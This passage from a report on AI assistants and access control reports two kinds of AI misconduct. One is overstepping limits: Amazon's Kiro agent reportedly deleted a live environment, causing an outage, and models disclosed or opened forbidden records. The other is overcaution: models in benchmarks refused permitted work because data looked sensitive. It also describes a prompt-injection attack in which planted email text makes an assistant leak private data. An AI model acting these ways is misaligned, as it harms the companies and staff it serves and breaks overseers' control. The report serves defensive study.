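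Stone said on June 1 that Meta had already fixed the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that more users complained the next day of losing their accounts, and that members of the hackers' Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Stone may still have been right, because some owners may have been slow to notice the loss, and people selling stolen accounts have reasons to exaggerate.

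Meta had some reason to keep its other support agents running. It told Isaac and Tan that, in the previous year, the agents had increased by 30% the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts. If that is accurate, removing all of them would leave many owners locked out. But that benefit doesn't justify letting an assistant reset a password before the system has confirmed who is asking.

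The company also introduced an agent for businesses that can take payments and connect to services such as Shopify, an online sales platform. Stack Overflow argued that the same kind of failure would do more damage in this agent, but neither it nor Isaac and Tan reported a similar flaw in the new product.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, can write software and change running systems. According to a Financial Times report summarized by The Decoder, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, and a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* adds that Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the software ran.

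Amazon confirmed the outage but blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the problem affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* identifies the region as one of two in mainland China and reports that Amazon considers the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

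An Amazon spokesperson said in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* that the engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected", which Amazon called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

Amazon is right that a person using the same role could have caused the same outage, but Kiro's choice of repair may also have mattered. The role determined what anyone using it could delete, and the Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to delete the environment. An engineer with the same permissions might have picked a less drastic repair. Amazon's published statement doesn't address this reported choice, so its explanation and the newspaper's could both be partly right.

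Kiro used the engineer's authority. Nobody is known to have benefited from the outage, and there is no sign that anyone intended it. The case is therefore little evidence about employees obtaining forbidden information, but it shows that an agent with an overly broad role can cause damage as well as disclose data.

### Who has to approve a change

Amazon said that by default Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action, though users can configure which actions it may take. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the resulting outages "entirely foreseeable". The engineers may have allowed the action in advance or approved it without looking closely, but Amazon hasn't said which.

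TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that, according to the newspaper's sources, the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers, but their output didn't go through the approval that human work normally would. Amazon later required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This suggests that it also saw the lack of a second reviewer as a weakness, even though it denied that AI caused the outage.

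A narrower role would have been the most dependable control, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the role didn't permit it. Some engineers need that permission, however, and for them a second person's approval matters more. A confirmation prompt shown only to the engineer who started the job is weaker, because that engineer already wants the job finished and may approve a destructive step along with a dozen harmless ones. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counted as a "peer" or whether the new rule covered access by an agent.

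The senior employee also described a second outage involving AI. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". No named source or document supports the claim of a second outage, so only the December outage counts as confirmed.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's retail business. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone removed the reference to AI before the staff meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

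According to another Fortune article (2026), Amazon also denied requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. This is consistent with the peer review rule at AWS, since a peer need not be senior. A colleague of the same rank can still stop an agent from deleting a live system if they read the proposed change before approving it.

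## Experiments on whether language models can enforce access rules

Another way to stop Omar would be to tell the model who he is. The assistant would keep its broad access to the payroll database, but its instructions would say that Omar is an engineer and that only payroll staff may see salaries. The model would then have to refuse Omar and answer Priya. Administrators might like this because they could write the rules in ordinary language and change them by editing a sentence. But the salary may already be in the model's context when the model decides whether to tell Omar.

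### Two kinds of error

A model that enforces access rules can make two kinds of mistakes: wrongful disclosure, which gives someone data that their role forbids, and wrongful refusal, which denies someone data that their role permits. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, counts both kinds equally.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted requests answered | 800 of 800 | 700 of 800 |
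| Forbidden requests refused | 100 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Wrongful disclosures | 100 | 0 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Model A answers half of the requests it should refuse. Model B refuses all of those requests but also refuses one in eight permitted ones. A company would want Model B for sensitive information such as salaries and Model A for harmless information such as the canteen menu, but accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Accuracy also depends on the share of requests that are forbidden. If only 1% were forbidden, a model that answered every request would be 99% accurate.

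Researchers therefore often also report an F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of forbidden requests that it refused. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Model A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Model B has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.80. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which a payroll department would not. The most useful number for Omar's case is 1 minus recall, the share of forbidden requests that get through.

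### Database permissions

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They added four roles to each of the 233 databases in Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions. One role could read everything, another only some tables, a third only certain columns of every table, and the last very little.

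A program then labeled each question "permit" or "deny" for each role. A query y complies with the policy for user u if it uses only tables and columns that the user is allowed to see, that is, if tab(y) ⊆ T_u and col(y, t) ⊆ C_u(t) for every table t that it uses. For example, if a user can read the table of students but not its email column, the model should refuse a question about students' email addresses.

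The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and three smaller models in two designs. In the one-step design, the model received the question, the database's structure and the user's permissions, and replied with a query or a refusal. In the two-step design, one model wrote the query without considering permissions, and a second model checked it against the policy. The table gives the F1 scores for refusals when the prompts contained no worked examples.

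| Model writing the query | Spider, one step | Spider, two steps | BIRD, one step | BIRD, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

Adding a separate checking step helped every model. The two-step scores are close together, apparently because GPT-4o-mini did the checking no matter which model wrote the query. When Llama or Mistral did the checking instead, in tests on Spider, roughly half of the refusals were wrong. Adding worked examples to the prompts lowered all eight two-step scores.

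The best two-step result on Spider was 0.883, with a recall of 0.868, so about 13 in 100 forbidden requests got through. On BIRD, the same combination let through only about 5 in 100, but 23% of its refusals were wrong.

In a third design, Klisura and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on examples of permitted and refused questions from Spider. Mistral scored 0.933 on new Spider questions, the highest in the study, but only 0.663 on BIRD, where it let through 19% of forbidden requests. A company that added a database or reorganized its roles might see a similar drop.

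Longer policies also lowered the two-step F1 on BIRD, from 0.904 with short policies to 0.690 with long ones, which averaged about 22,700 characters. The researchers report that leakage rose from 5.5% to 33%, but this is hard to reconcile with their recall of 0.974 for the long policies. Their precision and recall figures suggest that the model mostly erred by refusing requests it should have allowed. Mistral, one of the smaller models, sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway.

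These rules were precise enough for a program to label every question, and a company with rules like that can have the database enforce them without a model. The models did much worse in the more relevant case, where requests are in ordinary language and the rules are harder to apply. The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess, a collection of workplace requests that a model must grant in full, grant in part or reject. Even with a second checking step, its average F1 was 0.379 on the easy requests and 0.253 on the hard ones.

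### A fantasy game as a stand-in for a company

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tests a system for assistants that search documents. Administrators describe each role in a sentence or two. A model compares the user's question with those descriptions before the search, and the draft answer with them afterward. Between these two filters, the system steers the search toward documents that suit the role and checks that the answer is based on the documents it found.

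Real company files are rarely available to researchers, so this team used the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each class of character can cast only certain spells. A model should refuse a wizard who asks about a cleric's healing spell. With help from GPT-4o, the team wrote 389 requests, 261 forbidden and 128 permitted, and tested four models with roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters.

Qwen2.5 14B did best, with 85% accuracy and an F1 of 0.89. A conventional filter, which matched the user's role against each document's tags, reached 91% and 0.93 with the same model writing the answers. Lorenzo and colleagues conclude that their approach performs almost as well as the conventional filter. Readers can estimate the number of errors from the reported precision and recall.

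| | Model-based filters | Conventional filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests let through, of 261 | About 24 | About 5 |
| Permitted requests refused, of 128 | About 35 | About 32 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The difference in accuracy was only six percentage points, but it meant almost five times as many wrongful disclosures. The F1 of 0.89 is also less impressive than it sounds, because two-thirds of the requests were forbidden and a system that refused every request would have scored 0.80.

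The game probably made the conventional filter look worse than it would in an office. Some of its errors arose because the model knew the spells from its training and described them without the document. A model would not normally know what Omar's colleague earns unless the company had trained it on payroll data. On the other hand, matching tags is easy when every document is tagged correctly, which is not the case at most companies.

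### Training a model to know its users

Fine-tuning might make a model better at enforcing access rules than instructions do. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained models for two invented organizations with 20 roles each, in which managers inherited their staff's permissions. They tried small classifiers that only grant or deny a request, larger language models trained to do the same, and language models that either answer or refuse.

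Their best result was 90.0% accuracy, from a small classifier called ModernBERT Large. It refused 4.7% of permitted requests and granted 18.9% of forbidden ones. On a second set of requests, which GPT-4.1 mini had written to resemble office work, the most accurate model scored 89.3% but granted 25.2% of forbidden requests. Both are closer to Model A than to Model B. (Anyone comparing these papers should know that a "false positive" is a wrongly granted request for Almheiri and colleagues and a wrongly refused one for Lorenzo and colleagues.)

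The models rejected almost every request from a role that didn't exist in the organization. They did worse when a real employee asked for something outside their role, as in Omar's case. The best model rejected 82% of those requests in the first dataset and 75% in the second. Part of the problem may be that the researchers built the first dataset by sorting general-purpose questions into clusters and assigning the clusters to roles, so a forbidden question might not have looked sensitive.

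*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested two models on medical records with four levels of permission. The restricted details were already in the model's input, as they would be if an assistant had fetched the payroll record of Omar's colleague. With no rules in the prompt, both models disclosed restricted details about 97% of the time. Adding the rules reduced this to 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.2% for Qwen2.5 7B.

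The researchers then examined the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Changing the stated permission shifted these numbers in consistent directions, and a few directions accounted for most of the shift. PERMIT learns those directions and adjusts the hidden states along them to match the user's permission, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Leakage fell to 0.0% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen, and the answers kept most of the details users were entitled to. When requests included a false claim of higher rank, Llama leaked in 1.0% of cases with PERMIT and 14.0% with written rules alone.

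This is the best result here for a small model. PERMIT requires access to the model's hidden states, so a company that runs its own model could use it, but a customer of Copilot or ChatGPT can't. It also requires the software to supply the user's correct permission level. Sun and colleagues don't offer a formal guarantee and recommend PERMIT as an addition to existing access controls.

### Newer models in simulated companies

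Most of the models above were small, and all of them were old by late 2026. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025), an early benchmark that used fictional company data, found large differences in how models handled unauthorized requests, so results from an 8-billion-parameter model may be a poor guide to the best current models. Two benchmarks from November 2026 tested much stronger models.

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) created a fictional consulting firm for *SudoBench* in which, for example, only the head of strategy may use HR files. They tested ten models from around spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests came in pairs with identical wording, one permitted and one forbidden, and a model passed only if it carried out the first and declined the second. A model that always or never refused would therefore score zero.

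In one group of 45 pairs, the two requests differed only in the user's permissions. When the prompt left out the permissions, the models passed 4.9% of these pairs, which is chance, since the prompts for both requests were the same. When the prompt listed the permissions, they passed 51.8%. The researchers also examined four open-source agent systems, including OpenClaw, and found that none gives the model a list of the user's permissions.

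Across all 135 pairs, which included requests planted in documents, models that had full information about permissions and sources declined an average of 86% of forbidden requests and failed 37% of permitted ones. Results varied widely between models. Four models, including GPT-5.4, declined 98% to 100% of forbidden requests but completed only 33% to 61% of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of permitted requests but declined only 32% of forbidden ones.

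In 22% of 500 audited failures on permitted requests, the model refused because the material seemed sensitive, with remarks such as "this is HR data". A model like that would refuse Priya, whose job is to handle such data. Some other failures came from the test software or its limit of five turns, so the models deliberately refused less than 37% of the time. Siu and colleagues calculated that a fixed check blocking every forbidden action would raise the pass rate only from 49% to 63%, because a check can't make a model do permitted work it has declined.

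*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 model configurations, including GPT 6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 5.5, which are close to the newest available. The agents had to find the rules themselves. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient had to look up the payment policy and find out whether anyone had verified the recipient before opening the bank details. The 100 tasks again came in pairs, and the right decision depended on a fact somewhere in the company's records.

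GPT 6.2 Astra passed 59.8% of the pairs and Gemini 4 Neon 59.3%, but they failed in opposite ways. Astra explicitly refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. Neon did so for only 7.3%, but in 34.3% of the forbidden cases it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to, though it then declined the request every time.

Zhao and Lin count such a read as a violation, since the agent opened a confidential file without authority. For a company worried about what Omar learns, the read is much less serious than a disclosure, though the figure stays in the agent's working text and could appear in a later answer. If these reads didn't count as violations, Neon would have passed 92.7% of the pairs.

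The researchers used trial runs with models to choose the tasks and make them harder, and the tasks were all in Chinese, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary office use. In a separate set of English tasks, they added a checklist of about sixty words that named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm. On the 12 tasks with protected records, the checklist raised four models' pass rates from 31–86% to 97–100%. This result is encouraging, but 12 tasks is a small sample, and someone has to know which conditions to put on the checklist.

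Newer models seem to be better at enforcing access rules. GPT 6 Astra passed only 31.8% of the pairs that GPT 6.2 Astra was tested on. It took forbidden actions that went beyond reading a record in 7.9% of cases, compared with 2.0% for GPT 6.2 Astra.

### Expected disclosures in 100,000 requests

An assistant that summarizes documents correctly 95% of the time can be very useful, because the employee may notice a mistake, ask again or check the source, and most mistakes waste a few minutes. But once Omar has read his colleague's salary, nobody can undo the disclosure, and Omar has no reason to report it.

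The expected number of wrongful disclosures is N × q × e, where N is the number of requests, q is the share that are forbidden, and e is the share of forbidden requests that get through. If staff make 100,000 requests and 1% are forbidden, there are 1,000 forbidden requests. The table applies error rates from the experiments to those 1,000 requests.

| Source of the error rate | Forbidden requests that got through | Expected number in 100,000 requests |
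|---|---|---|
| Almheiri and colleagues, ModernBERT Large | 18.9% | 189 |
| Siu and colleagues, average of ten models | 14.4% | 144 |
| Klisura and colleagues, best two-step result on Spider | 13.2% | 132 |
| Lorenzo and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | 9% | 90 |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B with PERMIT | 2.5% | 25 |
| Zhao and Lin, GPT 6.2 Astra, not counting reads alone | 2.0% | 20 |

These numbers are not forecasts, because the 1% is an assumption, some of the tests were deliberately difficult, and the two November 2026 benchmarks include forbidden actions as well as disclosures. But the calculation shows why a good overall score isn't reassuring. A model that let 20 forbidden requests through and made no other mistakes would be 99.98% accurate over the 100,000 requests.

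To get the expected number down to one, the company would need a model that let through only 1 in 1,000 forbidden requests, which would be hard to establish by testing. If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Gemini 4 Neon carried out no forbidden actions in 292 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1%, or 10 cases in the example. The attempts also repeated the same 100 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than attempts at 292 different tasks would be.

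Employees can also ask more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but rewording the question can change the result. A database that checks permissions gives Omar the same answer however he phrases the question.

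Fixed checks also fail, as Copilot's data loss prevention fault and the many overshared folders show. But an administrator can stop an error caused by a bad entry on an access list by finding and correcting the entry, whereas nobody can correct a model's 2% error rate that way. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a small simulation with 21 questions in which a policy check outside the model cut leakage from 33% to zero.

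### Requests that the permissions allow

The best argument for letting a model judge access is that permissions can't express everything a company cares about. A fixed check would let Priya look up her manager's pay and let Omar open the forgotten spreadsheet, but a model can read the conversation and the document, and might notice that an engineer has no evident reason to see a table of salaries.

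Zhao and Lin's results give this some support. Many of their tasks depended on facts that an ordinary access list doesn't contain, such as whether a customer had consented or whether a newer policy had replaced an old one. On the 58 tasks where reading records was harmless, Gemini 4 Neon passed 94.8% of the pairs. *CI-Work* (2026) tests something closer to Priya's case. It measures how much sensitive material an agent includes in a message when it has access to the material but the context makes sharing it inappropriate.

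Judging Priya's purpose is harder than either of these tasks. She looks up salaries all day, so a request about her manager may look like any other unless she says why she is asking. A model suspicious enough to stop her would probably also interrupt a lot of legitimate payroll work, as the refusals over "HR data" suggest.

The error rates matter less if the model only checks requests that the permissions already allow. An improper request that it misses would have gone through anyway, so the main drawback is wrongful refusals. The assistant could reduce these by sending doubtful requests to a person instead of refusing them. Zhao and Lin likewise treat an agent's judgment as one layer of defense and recommend human approval when the evidence is inconclusive.

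## A proposal to check the permissions of everyone in a conversation

A fixed permission check gives the same result however Omar words his question. But in route C, Priya's assistant puts a payroll figure into a document she and Omar share, and no software checks Omar's permissions. End-user credentials don't prevent this, because the assistant is already using Priya's sign-in.

In September 2025, Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft proposed participant-aware access control, in which an assistant uses content only if everyone involved in the interaction is allowed to see it. They apply this rule to the documents an assistant retrieves, the text it generates and the data a company uses to train a model. In their position paper, they mostly argue for the design rather than measure it, but Microsoft has built part of it into a product.

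### Alice's reply to Bob

In the paper's main example, Alice asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Bob. The assistant searches her mailbox and finds the revenue of Project X. Alice is allowed to see that figure, so a check on the requester's permissions passes and the figure goes into the text the model works from. But Bob, who will read the reply, may not be allowed to know the revenue. Bhatt and colleagues show that Bob can exploit this gap by planting instructions in his email that make the assistant reveal private information in a form Alice may not notice.

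A check on the requester alone lets the assistant use a document if the requester may open it. The proposed rule lets the assistant use the document only if everyone involved may open it. For the reply to Bob, the people involved are Alice and Bob, plus Charlie if the email also goes to him. In a shared document, they include everyone who can read it. The check happens before the model receives the content, so the model can't reveal anything the check withholds.

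Applied to Omar and Priya, the rule would change the result in two of four cases.

| Case | Restricted content used if the system checks only the account that signs in? | Used if it checks everyone involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Omar asks about pay, and the salary spreadsheet is open to all staff | Yes | Yes |
| Omar asks an agent that signs in as Priya | Yes | No |
| Priya's assistant edits a document that Omar can read | Yes | No |
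| Priya looks up her manager's pay | Yes | Yes |

The rule also covers the confused deputy case in the second row, because Omar is involved in the conversation regardless of whose sign-in the connector uses. The assistant would need some way to look up Omar's rights in the payroll system, which is hard if that system has no record of him.

Bhatt and colleagues allow one exception. If Alice reviews the draft before it goes out, the assistant may ask for her explicit consent to use content that Bob can't open. If the assistant sends email by itself, it has to leave that content out.

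Copilot in Teams group chats, which Microsoft has offered in public preview, works much like this. It answers using the data available to the person who asked. If everyone in the chat can open the sources, they all see the answer at once. Otherwise, the person who asked gets a private preview and can approve or reject it. Topedia's *Adding Copilot as a participant in Teams chats* (2026) describes the same step.

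Asking for consent protects a restricted file less than excluding it does, because a person who reads a draft can miss information disguised in it. The request for consent should therefore name the restricted file as well as show the text. Microsoft's instructions describe only a preview of the response.

Bhatt and colleagues want Alice to keep control over "her sensitive information", but the approval step would also let Priya release a colleague's salary, which isn't hers to share. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected in 1992 to individual employees passing on access to information that belongs to the organization. However, Priya could always have typed the salary into the chat herself, so the approval step gives her no new power, and it makes accidental disclosure less likely.

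### Models trained on company documents

A fine-tuned model needs a different check, because it can answer without fetching a file that has an access control list (ACL). Bhatt and colleagues therefore check permissions before the company gives someone access to the model, and allow access only if that person may read every document in its training data. If Alice and Charlie can read all of those documents but Bob lacks access to one, only Alice and Charlie can use the model.

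The company doesn't have to work out what the model memorized. If training started from a public model, anything the model learned after that came from documents that each user could have opened anyway, so the rule covers paraphrases as well as exact copies. When several people share a conversation, the assistant needs a model that all of them may use. If Bob works for another company, there may be no such model, and the assistant would then have to use a public one.

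A company that trains one model on all its private files may find that nobody is allowed to use it. Training a separate model for each employee would avoid this but would be prohibitively expensive. The company therefore has to choose the training documents and the model's users together.

To make that choice, Bhatt and colleagues draw the ACLs as a bipartite graph, with documents on one side and people or groups on the other. Lines run only between the two sides, joining each document to the people or groups on its ACL. A biclique is a set of documents and a set of groups in which every group is joined to every document. Any biclique satisfies the rule, so a company can train a model on the biclique's documents and give the model to the biclique's groups.

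Suppose Priya and Omar's company has four documents and three groups.

| Document | Payroll | Human resources | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay-grade guide | Yes | Yes | No |
| Salary table | Yes | No | No |

Three bicliques are worth considering. The others are smaller versions of these, with a group or document left out for no benefit.

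| Groups that get the model | Training documents | Size (groups × documents) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Handbook | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Payroll and human resources | Handbook, policy, guide | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Payroll | All four | 1 × 4 = 4 |

Adding the salary table to the middle model would prevent human resources from using it. Giving engineering access to that model would require removing two of its three documents. Omar can use only the model that covers the handbook, which he could read himself.

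The middle option scores highest when the measure counts groups. If it counts people instead, and payroll has 5 people, human resources 10 and engineering 300, the handbook model scores 315, the middle one 45 and the last 20, which puts the least useful model far ahead. The paper's method lets a company set a minimum number of documents, and a minimum of two would rule out the handbook model. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest giving extra weight to important users or documents, but leave this for future work.

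### Searching for the largest biclique

If an administrator already knows which groups should get the model, the software goes through the documents once and keeps those that all those groups can open. The task is difficult when the administrator has no preference and wants the largest biclique.

Three groups give only seven combinations to try, but 40 give more than a trillion (2⁴⁰ − 1). Better algorithms can skip many of them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the graph.

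Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut in which their software takes each distinct ACL in the collection as a starting set of groups. For each set, it collects every document that all of those groups can open, then adds any other group that can open all of those documents. It discards results below the minimum sizes and picks the remaining result with the largest product. The example has three distinct ACLs, which produce the three rows of the second table.

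This approach suits companies, where a few ACLs often govern many files. A company with a million documents and 500 distinct ACLs needs about 500 passes through the collection. In the worst case, where every document has its own ACL, the running time grows with the square of the number of documents.

The shortcut finds the true maximum if the best set of groups appears as an actual ACL, but otherwise it can miss it. Suppose payroll, human resources and engineering can open one document, while payroll, human resources and legal can open another. Starting from either ACL gives three groups and one document, a size of 3. The software never tries payroll and human resources alone, which would give two groups and two documents, a size of 4. A miss like this makes the model less useful but doesn't expose anything, because the software still picks a biclique.

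### Copilot Tuning

Microsoft offers an early version of this method in Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own files. The person building a model chooses SharePoint files to train it on and the security groups that should have access to the model. Microsoft says the software leaves out any file those groups can't open, warns the builder about unavailable sources and suggests more groups. If Priya chose all four documents and gave the payroll and human resources groups access to the model, the software would leave out the salary table.

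The product has had few customers. Before April 2026, Microsoft limited it to early-access customers, and it required at least 5,000 Copilot licenses. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how much training material the rule excluded or whether the resulting models were good enough to be worth building.

The check also goes out of date quickly. Copilot Tuning copies the chosen files and records their permissions at the time of tuning. If the company later restricts the pay-grade guide to payroll, human resources can keep asking the model about it until an administrator changes the model's permissions, because Microsoft doesn't carry such changes over automatically. Data loss prevention rules on the original files don't cover the copy either. Microsoft sensibly recommends treating each model "as a copy of the trained data", but nobody can delete a single document from it, so the company has to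 withdraw the whole model from human resources or train a new one without the guide.

It is less clear whether the rule still applies when sharing settings change after training. The admin guide says an agent's owner can change who may use it at any time and doesn't mention a new check against the training files. Microsoft's overview of the product says builders share agents with people who already have access to the model. Unless the software enforces that, a builder could get around the rule just by changing the sharing settings.

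### Are the alternatives only probabilistic?

Bhatt and colleagues argue that filters, system isolation and privacy-preserving training offer only probabilistic protection, meaning that they prevent some leaks but aren't guaranteed to prevent all of them. They say a company that handles confidential data needs deterministic checks that it can prove correct.

The proposal's best argument against filters is that the wording of a request doesn't show who will read the answer. Alice's manager might email her to ask for Project X's revenue, and Bob might ask for the same thing in the same words. Even a better filter couldn't tell these requests apart if it examined only the wording. Filters on the assistant's replies have the same problem unless they know what each reader may open. The argument doesn't apply to models that receive the user's permissions, but in the experiments described earlier,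 those models still let through between 2% and 19% of forbidden requests.

The label fits system isolation less well. The paper's example is CaMeL, a deterministic control that fixes the assistant's steps from the user's request, so that text in a retrieved document can't change them. Bhatt and colleagues object that a leak can happen within the permitted steps, since replying to Bob legitimately involves searching Alice's mailbox and writing to him. The objection is fair, but it means CaMeL controls the wrong thing for this purpose, not that it works only some of the time.

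Differential privacy is a way of training in which adding or removing any one record barely changes the result. Formally, a training procedure M must satisfy Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The guarantee is probabilistic, but it is a proven limit, which makes it much stronger than a filter.

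Bhatt and colleagues note that a useful model often requires a large ε, which weakens the guarantee, and that the guarantee covers single records, while a company's secrets tend to be spread over many. If ε is 0.1, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. For k related records, the limit is e^(kε). If a plan for layoffs appears in 100 emails, the limit is therefore e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is no protection in practice. Reducing the limit for all 100 emails to 1.1 would require an ε of 0.001 and much more noise in training.

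The argument holds for layoffs and strategy, but it is weaker for a fact that appears in only one record, such as the complaint in a single support ticket. Differential privacy might let a company train a widely shared model on tickets that no employee is allowed to read in full, which the all-documents rule would forbid.

The proof for participant-aware access control also holds only if the ACLs are right, the system knows who is involved, and the software applies the check on every path to the model. The term "deterministic" describes how the check behaves when it works. Fault CW1226324, in which Copilot summarized email that a fixed rule should have kept from it, shows how the third condition can fail.

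Microsoft's guide to customizing Copilot also suggests supplementing fixed checks with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding preferred behavior, to make models avoid sensitive sources. By the paper's standard, this protection is probabilistic, but adding it does no harm because document permissions still apply to whatever Copilot retrieves.

### What the rule lets through and what it withholds

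If Omar and everyone else in a chat can open the overshared salary spreadsheet, the assistant may use it, and Copilot Tuning may train on it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that companies have to find and repair wrong ACLs. The repair takes longer with a tuned model, because correcting the spreadsheet's permissions doesn't remove the figures from the model.

The rule doesn't depend on why someone is asking. When Priya looks up her manager's pay in a private chat, she is the only participant, so P ⊆ A(d) is just the ordinary check on the requester, and the proposal adds nothing to it.

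The check also does little to limit what people who are added later can see. Priya's assistant might correctly determine that all five readers of a document can open a file, and then use that file in the document. A month later, Priya might share the document with Omar, who can't open the file. Bob can likewise forward Alice's reply to anyone. People have always been able to share their own writing this way, but they usually know where its contents came from, whereas Priya may not know which files her assistant used.

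Companies would probably complain most about how much the rule withholds. Suppose each person in a chat can open 80% of the relevant files, independently of the others. Five people would have 33% of the files in common (0.8⁵), and ten would have 11%. Real teams have more files in common because their members tend to have the same permissions, but a single outside contractor can limit the assistant to public material. In a document open to the whole company, the assistant could use only files that the whole company can open, even if only two people ever read it.

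Some of that loss is intended, since Priya's assistant shouldn't put salaries in a document Omar can read. But the rule excludes the whole of a restricted spreadsheet, even though she might want only a harmless total from it. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how often this would happen. If it happened often, employees would probably approve every request for consent without reading it, or ask in a private chat and paste in the answer. Pasting in answers would bring back the original leak with no check.

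### Later work

Later authors have mostly applied similar rules in other settings or tried different methods, rather than disputing the paper's argument. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people. It found that proposed remedies covered some risks much better than others. The review included only studies that argued that a specific risk existed, so it can't show how common such problems are.

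Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, argues for nearly the same rule in workplace chat. Kolhe borrows an example from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital sign-in. In the example, a finance chief's agent answers a junior analyst's budget question in a Slack channel and reveals the chief executive's salary to everyone there. The remedy is to identify the data that every member of the channel is allowed to see and give the agent a credential that can access only that data.

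The example is convincing, but Kolhe's real cases don't support it well. They are four security flaws from 2025, all of which outsiders could exploit. In three, data could leave through a web address, so the recipient would not have appeared on a list of people in the channel. In the fourth, an attacker could impersonate an employee, and the check would have approved the attacker as that employee. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing identities and permissions.

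*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) extends the idea to an assistant's memory. A remembered fact often has no access control list, so Liu's system records who was present when the assistant learned it. The assistant may use the fact later only if everyone now present was also present then. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public information. Bhatt and colleagues don't settle what should happen in that case.

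In Liu's 79 synthetic test scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model. Liu points out that this follows from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software follows the rule. Liu also audited the routes by which stored facts can reach the model and found that summaries combining facts from several conversations are hard to check, because they may have no single audience. Liu's system makes these summaries available only to the assistant's owner.

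Liu accepts some excessive blocking. If Priya discusses an office move with Omar and, separately, with her manager, all three know about it. The assistant still won't mention the move in a group chat with them, because neither earlier conversation included all three. Letting it infer that everyone already knows would mean relying on its judgment of the content, which the rule exists to avoid.

Other research relies more on the model to protect information. In the benchmark *MuPPET* (2026), an assistant joins a group chat with its owner's private memories already in its instructions, so only the model's behavior keeps them from the group. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts a shared model's internal states to match the user's permissions, an approach similar to that of Sun and colleagues. Both designs avoid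 the blunt exclusions of the all-participants rule but lose its guarantee.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the assistant's task as maximizing Σ wᵢUᵢ(a), the weighted sum of an action a's benefits to each user i, subject to a ∈ F, the set of actions that the access policy permits. Making the policy a constraint rules out a prohibited disclosure however useful the answer would be, whereas if privacy were a term in the sum, a sufficiently useful answer could outweigh the harm of disclosure.

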